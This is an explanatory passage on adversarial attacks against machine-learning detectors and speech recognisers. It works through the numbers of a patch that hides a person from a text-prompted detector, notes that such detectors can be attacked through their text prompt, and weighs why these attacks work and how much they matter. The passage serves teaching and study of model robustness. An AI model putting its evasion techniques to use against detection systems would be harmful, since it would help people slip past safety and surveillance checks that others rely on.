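Hiding from a detector is harder when its operator can choose the names it searches for. Suppose each name and each object is represented by two feature values, with "person" at (1, 0) and "pedestrian" at (0.96, 0.28), and the detector reports a match when the dot product of their features exceeds 0.5. A man at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.80 for "person" and 0.94 for "pedestrian". If a patch moves his features to (0.28, 0.96), the scores fall to 0.28 and 0.54. The detector now misses him if the operator typed "person" but still finds him if the operator typed "pedestrian". To stay hidden, he would have to optimise the patch over many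 descriptions.

Unlike fixed-label detectors, detectors that take a text prompt can also be vulnerable through that text. An attacker who can influence the prompt, for example through a product description that software passes to the detector, may not need to change the image.

### Why the attacks work, and whether they matter

Serban and colleagues found no generally accepted explanation for adversarial examples. One proposal is that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes add up. For example, if a linear score gives each of 80,000 audio samples a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every sample by 0.001 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 0.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.003. This would explain why computed perturbations do so much more damage than noise. But networks with less linear components were only somewhat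 more robust, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

Another proposal is that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't use, and that different models learn the same patterns. This would explain transfer between image classifiers well. The nine copies of DeepSpeech are harder to explain this way, because they learned from the same recordings but no chosen sentence transferred between them. They may still share many such patterns, since a whole sentence is harder to transfer than a single label.

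The surveys also disagree about how much adversarial examples matter in practice. Serban and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply remove or cover the sign. The same objection applies to many speech attacks, because a burglar who knows a house is empty can play an ordinary recorded command. Small perturbations matter most when a person has to perceive the original content or must not notice the attack. The caller is a good example because her friend has to understand her, while the pedestrian is a weaker one because an umbrella might hide him just as well as a patterned shirt.
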